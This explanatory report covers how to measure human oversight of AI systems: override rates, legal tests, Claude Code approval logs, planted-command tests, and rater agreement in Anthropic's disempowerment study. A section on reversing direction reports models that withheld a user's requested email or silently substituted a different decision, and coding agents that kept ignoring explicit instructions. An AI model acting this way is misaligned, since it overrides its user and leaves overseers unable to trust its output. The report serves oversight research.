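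Article 14 doesn't yet apply, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Technical standards that would help companies show compliance are also late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

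The article covers what overseers are able to do and sets no target for how often they do it. A company could comply with very few overrides if its system rarely went wrong and staff could stop it when it did. If staff had no way to interpret the outputs they were rejecting, the company would not comply even with hundreds of overrides.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can try to avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score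 was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was too low.

That finding in effect describes an override rate close to zero. It helped show that the score was deciding the outcome, although the court didn't say how many exceptions a bank would need to make to change that conclusion. Having staff approve a few low-scoring applicants at random wouldn't be a sensible fix, because it would raise the override rate without adding any human judgement to the other decisions.

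According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), the GDPR's test is whether a human was in the chain of decision, while the AI Act's test is whether the oversight is effective. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision but never exercises judgement is in the chain without being an overseer. Effective oversight can also consist of watching a stream of automated decisions and stepping in occasionally, without approving any of them individually. The paper's description of the GDPR seems slightly too simple after the SCHUFA ruling, because the presence of a bank employee didn't settle that case. But the distinction explains why the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight, and why the person with the lowest override rate in a company may still have the most control.

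### Comparing overrides with errors

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes judging the override rate for AI systems that write, protect and test software against how often those systems are wrong. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". The other proposed indicators include planted errors and a record of the reviewer's own judgement before seeing the machine's. The paper reports no experiment on whether these measures work.

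The comparison can reveal some failures with certainty. With both rates expressed as a share of all decisions:

```
errors that got through     ≥ error rate − override rate
right decisions overturned  ≥ override rate − error rate
```

Suppose an assistant decides refund requests and gets 8% of them wrong. If staff override 3% of its decisions, at least 5% of all decisions are mistakes that staff left in place, even if every override was correct. If staff override 20%, at least 12% of all decisions were correct ones that staff overrode. If staff override exactly 8%, both minimums are zero, and comparing the two rates doesn't show whether staff overrode the mistaken decisions or correct ones.

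In the Seoul data, doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the panel considered 92.7% irrelevant. But the doctors overrode 15 of the 28 alerts the panel considered relevant, so the similar rates do not show that they overrode the right ones.

Ghanem's rule about operators who never override also needs a large enough number of decisions. The chance that a machine makes no mistakes in a run of decisions, if its mistakes are independent, is:

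```
P(no errors in n decisions) = (1 − error rate)^n
```

With an error rate of 1%, there is an 82% chance that 20 decisions contain no errors, so a careful reviewer would usually have nothing to override. That chance falls below 5% only at about 300 decisions. If the reviewer can spot only half the errors, it takes about 600 decisions for the chance of no overrides to fall that low. Individual users may approve only a few dozen actions by an AI agent in a month, so a month without overrides is weak evidence that they are not reviewing carefully.

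The error rate is also hard to obtain, because someone has to decide which of the machine's decisions were wrong. In Seoul, this took three clinicians and a reading of each patient's record. Even when the error rate is known, it is unfair to blame a reviewer for missing errors that nothing on the screen would have revealed. The child-welfare workers could look up the correct family history, but a bank employee who sees only a credit score can't tell whether it is wrong.

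Without a measure of the system's errors, neither a low nor a high override rate establishes whether staff are in control. Staff may rarely override a system because it is good, because they don't read its outputs, or because disagreeing with it gets them into trouble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) therefore recommends that overriding should not harm a person's career. Where it does, a low rate may come from employees who noticed every mistake and kept quiet, which would be a failure of autonomy more than of attention. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't by itself show good oversight, and recommends also looking at people's reasons and review times.

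Good oversight can also reduce overrides by preventing the mistakes that prompt them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs as they appear from changing the system after watching it over a longer period. A developer who notices that an assistant keeps refusing valid refunds and fixes the rule has exercised more control than a colleague who overturned 50 of those refusals one at a time, but the override log would show only the colleague's work. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, which is closer to what regulators want but much harder to measure from a log.

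Decisions that people accept deserve at least as much scrutiny as those they override. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest auditing a sample of agreements for signs of rubber-stamping. For the refund assistant, a company could pick 300 approved decisions at random and have a second person decide them again from the customers' files without seeing the earlier answers. If that person found 24 mistakes, the company could check whether the employee who approved each one had access to the evidence needed to catch it, and whether they had opened the file.

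## Interrupting, delegating and starting actions

The refund assistant makes decisions one at a time, so a second person can check any of them later. An AI agent is harder to follow because a single instruction may set off dozens of actions. The user can approve each action, interrupt the agent, correct it afterwards or give it a new task. They can also delegate, which means letting the agent act without their approval at each step.

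Claude Code, an agent that the AI company Anthropic makes for programmers, writes a log entry whenever someone or something decides whether an action may go ahead. The entry records a decision and its source. In an ordinary interactive session, the main combinations are:

| What happened | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose "Yes" | accept | `user_temporary` |
| The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" | accept | `user_permanent` |
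| A setting, a saved rule or the current mode allowed the action without asking | accept | `config` |
| The user chose "No" | reject | `user_reject` |
| The user closed the question without answering | reject | `user_abort` |

An analyst who ignores the source would credit the user with every automatic approval. Even an analyst who checks it can't tell from the entry whether `config` refers to a rule the user wrote, a policy the employer set or an action that is always allowed. If Ana chooses "don't ask again" once and the agent then runs 200 matching commands, the log will contain one approval from her and 200 from `config`. Whether she controlled those 200 commands depends largely on whether she understood what the rule would allow.

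The log records corrections as ordinary messages. By default it stores a message's length but not its text, so a correction such as "that's the wrong folder" can't be distinguished from a thank-you of the same length. The entry for a new message also appears on turns that Claude Code starts by itself, so counting these entries would overstate how often users started a turn.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

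Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. The autonomy in the title is the agent's. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
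|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters" rather than approving every action.

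The company also had Claude, its own AI model, work out why people interrupt, from a sample of 500,000 interruptions and the conversations around them:

| Reason Claude assigned | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
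| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

These five reasons cover 68% of interruptions, though nobody asked the users why they interrupted. Only the first reason clearly fits someone watching for mistakes, and it also includes people who supplied a fact they had forgotten to mention.

A second part of the study examined individual tool calls, such as one edit to a file, by agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who delegate more.

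Claude also produced these labels, judging task complexity and whether a person was involved. In manual checks, it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Both percentages are therefore upper bounds. The gap between them is also uncertain, because the mistakes could be more common on one kind of task.

Anthropic lists other limits. The data comes from one company's models over a few months, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations. Claude Code is mostly used for software, which people can test before release, so supervision may develop differently in law or medicine. The product also required approval of each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people switching off a setting they never wanted.

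### Other explanations for more interruptions

A longer turn gives the user more opportunities to interrupt, so the rate per turn can rise even if people watch no more closely. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up covering about 400,000 sessions, found that an instruction typically set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Suppose every action has the same chance of prompting an interruption:

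```
P(interruption in a turn) = 1 − (1 − chance per action)^(number of actions)
```

If a user has a just over 1% chance of interrupting at each action, the chance of an interruption is 5% in a turn of five actions and nearly 12% in a turn of 12. This increase is larger than the one in the February study, even though the user is paying the same amount of attention. The comparison is rough because the follow-up graded expertise at the task, not time spent with the product. Interruptions per action would still be a better measure than interruptions per turn.

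More ambitious tasks could have the same effect, as Anthropic acknowledges. People interrupted more often on complex tasks, and in the follow-up study the estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. That average covers all users, so the increase doesn't show that individuals took on harder work as they gained experience. Comparing new and experienced users on equally complex tasks would help separate the effect of experience from that of task complexity.

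The rise could also come from survivorship, because people who dislike the product stop using it. To reach 750 sessions before the February study came out, someone would have needed to run about five a day, so the most experienced users were an unusually committed group. Suppose that 25 of 100 newcomers interrupt 11% of their turns and the other 75 interrupt 3%, for an average of 5%. If 24 of the first group and eight of the second are still using the product months later, the average rises to 9%, although nobody has changed how often they interrupt. Novices do seem to give up more easily, abandoning 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. But people who abandon a session may keep using the product, and only following the same accounts over time would show how much of the rise comes from people leaving.

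Impatience probably explains only part of the rise. If 17% of experienced users' interruptions happened because the agent was slow or did too much, they would account for about 1.5 percentage points of those users' 9% interruption rate, which is less than the 4-point rise. However, the published breakdown of reasons combines new and experienced users, and nearly a third of interruptions fall outside the listed categories.

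The two increases may also come from different people. If automatic approval covered 40% of experienced users' turns, and users interrupted none of those but 15% of the rest, the overall interruption rate would still be 9%. If Anthropic's interpretation is right, users interrupt often within the automatically approved sessions, so an analyst should check the rate for those sessions separately.

Fewer interventions can also look like good news. Anthropic reports that its staff intervened in Claude Code sessions 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The drop is reassuring only because the company also reports that the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

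Data from outside Anthropic doesn't reproduce the trend. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over time. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic found that it asked questions more often than people interrupted it. Individual users could still have interrupted more over time without raising the overall rate if inexperienced users kept joining. The developers are also early adopters who chose to publish their work, so they may not be typical users.

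### Approvals and corrections in later data

Later figures suggest that people mostly didn't review each action carefully before approving it, so moving to automatic approval may not remove much of a check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of whole plans. Most single requests are for safe, routine commands, and a plan offers more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that people read plans and ignore single requests.

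A planted dangerous command is a stronger test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more earlier requests. Habit could explain the drop, although testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, an approval here is very weak evidence of control, because most testers approved a command they should have refused.

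That doesn't mean interruptions work better. Deleting a folder can take less than a second, so someone watching an automatically approved session may see the command only after it has run. Researchers could test the monitoring interpretation by simulating a harmful action in such a session and recording whether experienced users stop the agent in time.

The meaning of automatic approval has also changed. In February, users had to turn it on. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had already chosen another default. In this mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. An analyst comparing July with September could see a large rise in delegation among people who had made no decision about it.

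Corrections are much more common than interruptions. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. This rate was about the same however much of the code the agent wrote. But when the agent wrote nearly all of it, the code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and agent wrote it together. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent correction evidently doesn't mean users catch the problems that matter.

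*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the same kind of message as evidence about the agent. Its 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, contained 16,118 episodes in which a developer's pushback revealed that the agent had gone wrong. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. A correction can show that the agent failed and that the user noticed, but it doesn't show that the user got what they wanted. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution in the conversation, and some agents kept ignoring an instruction after repeated complaints. Developers may have fixed other problems by hand, which a chat log won't record.

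### When starting an action shows control

Initiation means starting an action without a prompt from the system. It seems like better evidence of control than a refusal or an approval, because the user isn't merely responding to the system. Besides who typed the message, an analyst needs to know who set the goal, whether the system suggested the action, and whether the user could change direction later.

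In the typical session in Anthropic's follow-up study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Such delegation is compatible with autonomy, since Ana can want her accounts in order without caring which formula the agent uses. A model labelled each decision in the transcripts as either the user's or the agent's. If the agent proposes a plan and Ana agrees, either label would be partly wrong.

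The system often prompts the user's next step. In the February study, when Claude stopped by itself, the most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. A user who picks one is making a real choice, but from options the agent selected. If an email agent ends its reply with "Shall I also write to the suppliers?" and Ana types "yes", a log that records only the sender would show her starting a new task. The log would also need to record whether the agent's previous message had proposed the task.

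Follow-up messages in writing tasks raise the same problem. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) analysed what users of Bing Copilot and WildChat asked for after their first request. People revised their intentions, explored texts, asked questions, adjusted the style or added new content. A small group of these behaviours explained most of the variation between interactions. The researchers see these behaviours as signs that users shape the text rather than just accept it.

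Some follow-ups are better evidence of initiation than others. When Ana adds a paragraph about a conversation the assistant had no information about, the content must have come from her or someone she spoke to. A request for a friendlier tone may only be a reaction to a stiff draft. A revised intention is harder to interpret, because Ana may have changed her mind or the assistant may have misinterpreted her first request. Mysore and colleagues found that follow-up behaviour was correlated with what people were trying to write. Someone who switches between kinds of writing could therefore seem to gain or lose control when only the task has changed.

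Users also need to be able to reverse an earlier direction. *When History Overrides Intent* reports an experiment in which 360 people managed a fictional investment in a startup. They first wrote a letter supporting the company with an AI assistant. After another investor pulled out, all of them chose to withdraw and asked the assistant to write a cancellation letter. It did so for one group of 60, but for another group of 60 it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Participants could send the letter, request changes or hold it back.

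| Outcome | Requested letter (60 people) | Substituted letter (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent any letter | 53 (88.3%) | 52 (86.7%) |
| Sent a cancellation letter | 53 (88.3%) | 7 (11.7%) |
| Sent a suspension letter | 0 | 45 (75.0%) |

Logs from both groups would show a user starting a task, receiving a draft and approving it, with almost identical completion rates. Yet most people in the second group sent a letter that did not carry out their instruction. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how likely the assistant was to question their decision (2.57 in the second group and 2.52 in the first, on a seven-point scale).

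Some of them may have been content with the result. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, while 11 still wanted to cancel. Even in the group that received the right letter, 26 of 60 ended up preferring suspension. The researchers asked only after the letter had gone, so they can't tell who had changed their mind beforehand and who hadn't noticed the substitution.

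When the assistant openly resisted the request instead, fewer people sent a letter (47% to 60%, depending on how it resisted), but every letter was a cancellation. A company that measured control by completed tasks would wrongly prefer the silent substitution.

The scenario was fictional and the assistant followed a script, but real models sometimes behave this way. In another test in the paper, six models discussed a stock market listing with a simulated company founder. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models carried out the decision 9 times, withheld the email 45 times and replaced the decision with something like a pause 36 times. An analyst can detect this only by comparing the user's latest instruction with what the system did.

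### The corrective response ratio

One informal proposal is for users to track their own autonomy over time with a "corrective response ratio":

```
corrective response ratio = times the user corrects the AI / times the AI influences the user
```

Each user decides what counts as a correction or an influence and sticks to those standards, so the ratio compares people only with themselves. A rising ratio is supposed to show growing awareness. Avoiding comparisons between people is sensible, since they differ in how they work and what they count. The ratio also relies on users' own judgement, and often only they can say that an answer didn't fit what they wanted.

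The trouble is that the ratio, like the edit rate, depends on the assistant as well as the user. Suppose Ana receives 100 answers a week. She corrects every mistake she notices, and all the other answers influence her. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *d* is the share of mistakes she notices, then:

```
ratio = (e × d) / (1 − e × d)
```

| Situation | Wrong answers | Corrected | Missed mistakes | Influenced by | Ratio |
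|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 10 | 8 | 2 | 92 | 0.09 |
| Worse assistant, same attention | 30 | 24 | 6 | 76 | 0.32 |
| Worse assistant, less attention | 30 | 15 | 15 | 85 | 0.18 |

When the assistant gets worse, Ana's ratio more than triples, although she is no more attentive and misses three times as many mistakes. In the last row she notices only half the mistakes instead of 80%, and her ratio is still about twice what it was at the start.

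A better assistant would have the opposite effect. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of visible failures fell over time, so developers who corrected each failure would have had less to correct. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) start from the related problem that a recorded correction may make no sense if a different agent never makes the mistake. They replayed 89 coding sessions with simulated users, instructing some agents to avoid the actions that the original user had objected to and others to repeat them. The agents that avoided those actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, on a score that rewards meeting the user's goals with fewer messages. The score doesn't count corrections separately, but the result illustrates how much a user's workload can depend on the agent.

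The ratio's denominator is even harder to measure. A log can show that Ana accepted an answer but not whether it influenced her, and she can count only the influences she notices. If she misses half of them, her ratio will roughly double, so being less aware would make her look more autonomous. The ratio also counts all influence against the user, so it is closer to a measure of independence than of autonomy.

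Planted errors could fix the first problem. If Ana checked a similar set of answers every month, with a known number of mistakes of similar difficulty, she could track *d* directly and see whether she was becoming more or less likely to catch mistakes. Changes in the assistant wouldn't affect the result. To learn whether she still endorsed the answers she had accepted, she would have to reconsider some of them.

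## Agreement between raters who judge logged episodes

When a researcher can't ask Ana what she was thinking when she approved a message, they can ask other people to judge the record. If two readers label the same hundred episodes and mostly agree, the labels reflect something in the record and not just one reader's mood. This agreement, called inter-rater reliability, makes a label more trustworthy, but readers can also agree because they follow the same narrow rule or make the same mistake.

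### How raters label episodes

The researcher first decides where an episode begins and ends. If it begins when the draft appears, Ana may seem to blindly approve a message that she dictated almost word for word ten minutes earlier. The researcher then draws a sample. A random sample represents ordinary use but may contain hardly any failures of control, so researchers often add cases of whatever is rare and correct for the added cases when they estimate how common it is.

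A codebook defines each label, with examples and rulings on borderline cases. It should also let raters answer "can't tell", because otherwise the data won't show which labels were guesses. Raters usually try the codebook on a small batch of episodes, and the researcher then rewrites the parts they interpreted differently.

They then label the real sample without seeing each other's labels. Ideally they also don't know anything that could sway them, such as whether the email later led to a complaint or which version of the product the company hopes will do better. The researcher measures agreement before the raters discuss their disputes or hand them to a third person. Yoo and colleagues followed this order with their two reviewers in Seoul.

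Raters may have to answer very different questions about the same episode:

| Question | Example | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Did Ana change the recipients before sending? | A complete log |
| Was it appropriate? | Should she have changed them? | Knowledge of the task and of the facts at the time |
| Was she in control? | Did she know whom the assistant had chosen, and could she have changed it? | What was on screen, what she noticed and what she could do about it |

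A doctor who reads a relevant warning, understands it and wrongly ignores it has acted inappropriately but was in control. High agreement between raters about appropriateness therefore doesn't show that they can recognise control. It is even harder to judge whether someone endorsed a message as their own, because the record usually omits their reasons.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of episodes on which two raters chose the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters label two samples of 100 episodes:

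| Sample | Both say "in control" | Both say "not in control" | Only the first says "in control" | Only the second says "in control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Raw agreement is 92% in both samples. In the balanced sample, each rater labels half the episodes "in control", so two raters labelling at random at that rate would agree on about half of them. In the lopsided sample, each rater labels 94% of the episodes "in control", and random labelling would produce almost 89% agreement.

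```
kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

balanced:  chance = 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50     kappa = (0.92 − 0.50) / 0.50   = 0.84
lopsided:  chance = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887    kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / 0.113 = 0.29
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The lower figure is reasonable even though the raters disagreed eight times in each sample. In the lopsided sample, at least one rater saw a lack of control in ten episodes, but both did in only two of them. An auditor looking for failures of control would care mostly about those ten. Readers can't tell from kappa alone whether a low value comes from careless raters or from a sample with few failures, so a study should publish the whole table.

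### Ordered scales and larger panels

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. That makes sense for unordered labels such as "edited", "sent" and "discarded". On a scale that runs from none through mild and moderate to severe, confusing none with severe is worse than confusing none with mild. Weighted kappa handles this by giving each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the labels:

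```
weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)
```

With linear weights the penalty is the number of levels between the two labels, and with quadratic weights it is that number squared. Suppose two raters each use the four levels 25 times in 100 episodes and disagree on 24:

| The 24 disagreements | Plain kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
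| All one level apart | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| All between none and severe | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The choice of weights can move the result a long way, so researchers ought to make it before they see the labels.

Cohen's kappa, weighted or not, compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, can handle missing labels and suits both ordered and unordered scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the raters' labels were shuffled together. A company that gives each episode to three of its 20 reviewers would normally use alpha. Park and colleagues had three clinicians and reported a single kappa for each question, which must be either an average over pairs or a version of kappa for several raters.

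Alpha can rise when raters stop working independently. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyses SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts scored the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see each other's first scores. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of the rise may have come from experts reconsidering their own scores and the rest from deferring to colleagues, but alpha can't be used to distinguish the two.

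### From events to judgements

Kappa tends to be lower when raters judge what happened than when they only state it. In the Seoul studies, it was 0.82 for Yoo's question about overrides, but 0.47 and 0.28 for Park's questions about relevance and appropriateness. This is expected, because two raters can look up whether a dose changed but may weigh a severe infection against weak kidneys differently.

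The drop is partly an effect of the samples, though. Yoo and colleagues drew both overridden and non-overridden alerts of every type, apparently in equal numbers, so chance agreement was probably close to 50%. Park's panel finally approved 92.4% of the doctors' responses, which puts chance agreement at about 86%. Neither paper gives raw agreement, but it is possible to work backwards. The figures below assume two raters who used each label as often as it appears in the final results:

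| Question | Kappa | Raw agreement | Both raters chose the rarer label, out of the cases where either did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor override the alert? | 0.82 | 91% | 83% |
| Was the alert relevant? | 0.47 | 93% | 34% |
| Was the response appropriate? | 0.28 | 90% | 20% |

(For the first question neither label is rarer, and the 83% applies to both.)

On these assumptions, the clinicians disagreed about one case in ten or slightly fewer, whichever question they were answering, but they rarely identified the same doctors as having responded inappropriately. The panel's final count of 23 inappropriate responses therefore probably reflects the discussion afterwards more than independent judgement, and whoever argued best may have swayed that discussion.

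Agreement may drop in a similar way for conversations with chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic and by "interaction quality", which a model inferred from signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. According to a blog post about the paper, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, human annotators who labelled 149 public conversations reached a kappa of 0.46 for topic and only 0.13 for quality. The paper reports that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025, but it is hard to know what that ratio measures if people can barely agree on which interactions were good. The researchers also chose not to publish the instructions they gave the model for this label.

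### What a strict codebook costs

Raters can also reach very high kappas when they judge appropriateness. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reported a kappa of 0.93 for whether prescribers had been right to override warnings about drugs prescribed to patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 85 of 289 overrides appropriate, a much less lopsided split than in Seoul. By the same backward calculation, they agreed on about 97% of cases.

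Six clinicians wrote detailed criteria for judging the overrides. A reviewer first looked at six months of kidney test results for a steady decline, then searched the record for evidence that supported the prescriber's stated reason, and finally checked how the patient had responded to the drug and whether the prescriber had tried a substitute. The team kept revising the criteria until its members agreed on more than 90% of 50 randomly chosen overrides.

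Some of the agreement may come from the way the reviewers worked. A researcher extracted the relevant information from each record, and a physician then reviewed the case. The paper doesn't state that the physician was unaware of the researcher's conclusion. Even if the physician was unaware of it, two people who work from one extract will agree more than two who each search the whole record.

The criteria probably explain most of the agreement, since reviewers can easily agree that a test result lies near a threshold. But they also narrow the meaning of "appropriate". If a patient had refused the alternative drug and nobody wrote this down, reviewers applying the criteria could not count the refusal in the prescriber's favour. The most common reason for overriding was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In the comparison of doctors with nurse practitioners, reviewers accepted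 58 of the 180 overrides that gave this reason. Cho and colleagues mention that supporting evidence was sometimes hard to find in the records, so "inappropriate" in this study may partly mean "undocumented".

A codebook can make raters agree about control by replacing it with something easier to observe. For example, it could define a user as in control if she changes at least one word before sending. Kappa would be close to 1, and a script could replace the raters. But they would be measuring the edit rate, and a user who read her draft twice and found nothing to change would be labelled as not in control. A rule such as "the user understands what the assistant is about to do" comes much closer to control, but raters would disagree about it. When a revised codebook raises kappa, the researcher should look at which episodes changed label. The revision helped if raters now agree because the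 codebook explains an ambiguous case, but not if they agree because it tells them to ignore everything difficult.

Cho and colleagues left 39 overrides by physician assistants out of their comparison between professions because they couldn't tell whether a supervising doctor had seen the warning. Their reviewers could judge whether those prescriptions made clinical sense without knowing who had decided, but raters judging control would have needed to know.

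### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Few organisations can pay people to read a million conversations, so researchers increasingly give the codebook to a language model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this with 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They were looking for something close to a loss of autonomy. By their definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

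- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- their value judgements are not authentic to their own values
- their actions don't fit those values.

Deferring to someone or losing a skill does not in itself count as a loss of autonomy. A driver who relies on GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered. The definition therefore distinguishes autonomy from independence, much as self-determination theory does.

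A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are. For this reason the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning a situation in which it could happen, and looked separately for signs that it had happened. A doctor has this kind of potential influence over every patient, but it does harm only if the doctor's actions depart from what the patient considers good for them. The codebook grades three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe:

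| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI backs up questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

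It also grades four circumstances that could make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it and personal vulnerability.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then labelled the remaining 110,233. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer but still above one in 10,000, and about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

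Opus searched conversations for markers of actual disempowerment. Some users told Claude they regretted sending a message it had written, in phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Opus found actual distortion of actions in 0.018% of conversations (roughly 270). It found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048%, where people had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of these users expressed no regret because they still held the belief. Opus detected no actual distortion of value judgements.

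Sharma and colleagues think the figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. But regret doesn't reliably show that a message wasn't the person's own. A person can send a message that fully expresses what she thinks and regret it an hour later because the reply was cold. "It wasn't me" is better evidence than "I regretted it instantly" because it is about whose message it was rather than how things turned out.

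The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for each of the three kinds. Conversations that actually distorted beliefs also got above-average approval, while those that actually distorted value judgements or actions got much lower approval. A rating applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, a company that treated approval as evidence of autonomy would have been misled. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether the model, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

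### Checking the model's labels

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Opus's labels fell within one severity level of a human's. According to an appendix, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gives 350 labels. Opus chose exactly the same level for 260 of them (74.29%) and was within one level for 337 (96.29%).

Agreement "within one level" is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. Suppose a human labels 100 conversations and finds 40 with no potential, 30 mild, 20 moderate and 10 severe. A rater who answers "mild" every time without reading them would be within one level on 90 and match exactly on 30, but every version of kappa would be zero. The paper doesn't report a kappa, which would have corrected for this.

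Agreement within one level also includes some errors that affect the results. The rates by subject include moderate and severe conversations but not mild ones, so a conversation that the human rated mild and Opus rated moderate is counted. Opus was one level off on 77 labels (22%), but the paper doesn't report how many of these errors were between mild and moderate. The researchers chose Opus over Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Sonnet came within one level of the human's label less often (90.29%), though it matched the label exactly slightly more often (75.71%).

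Because there was only one human labeller, we also can't know how often two people would have agreed. Opus did about as well as a person could if two careful readers would have matched on 75% of labels, but badly if they would have matched on 95%.

The labels for actions were among the harder ones, and the codebook may be part of the reason. It labels a user "moderate" who has the AI write a work email, replies "Perfect, I'll send this" and returns ten minutes later with another. But it labels professional emails "none" if they raise no moral or personal issue and the user makes the substantive decisions. This user's routine replies could fit either label. The codebook also treats repeated pushback as a sign that users are clarifying their own values, which makes refusal a proxy for autonomy again, although raters are told not to credit someone who questions the AI and then accepts its increasingly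 confident claims.

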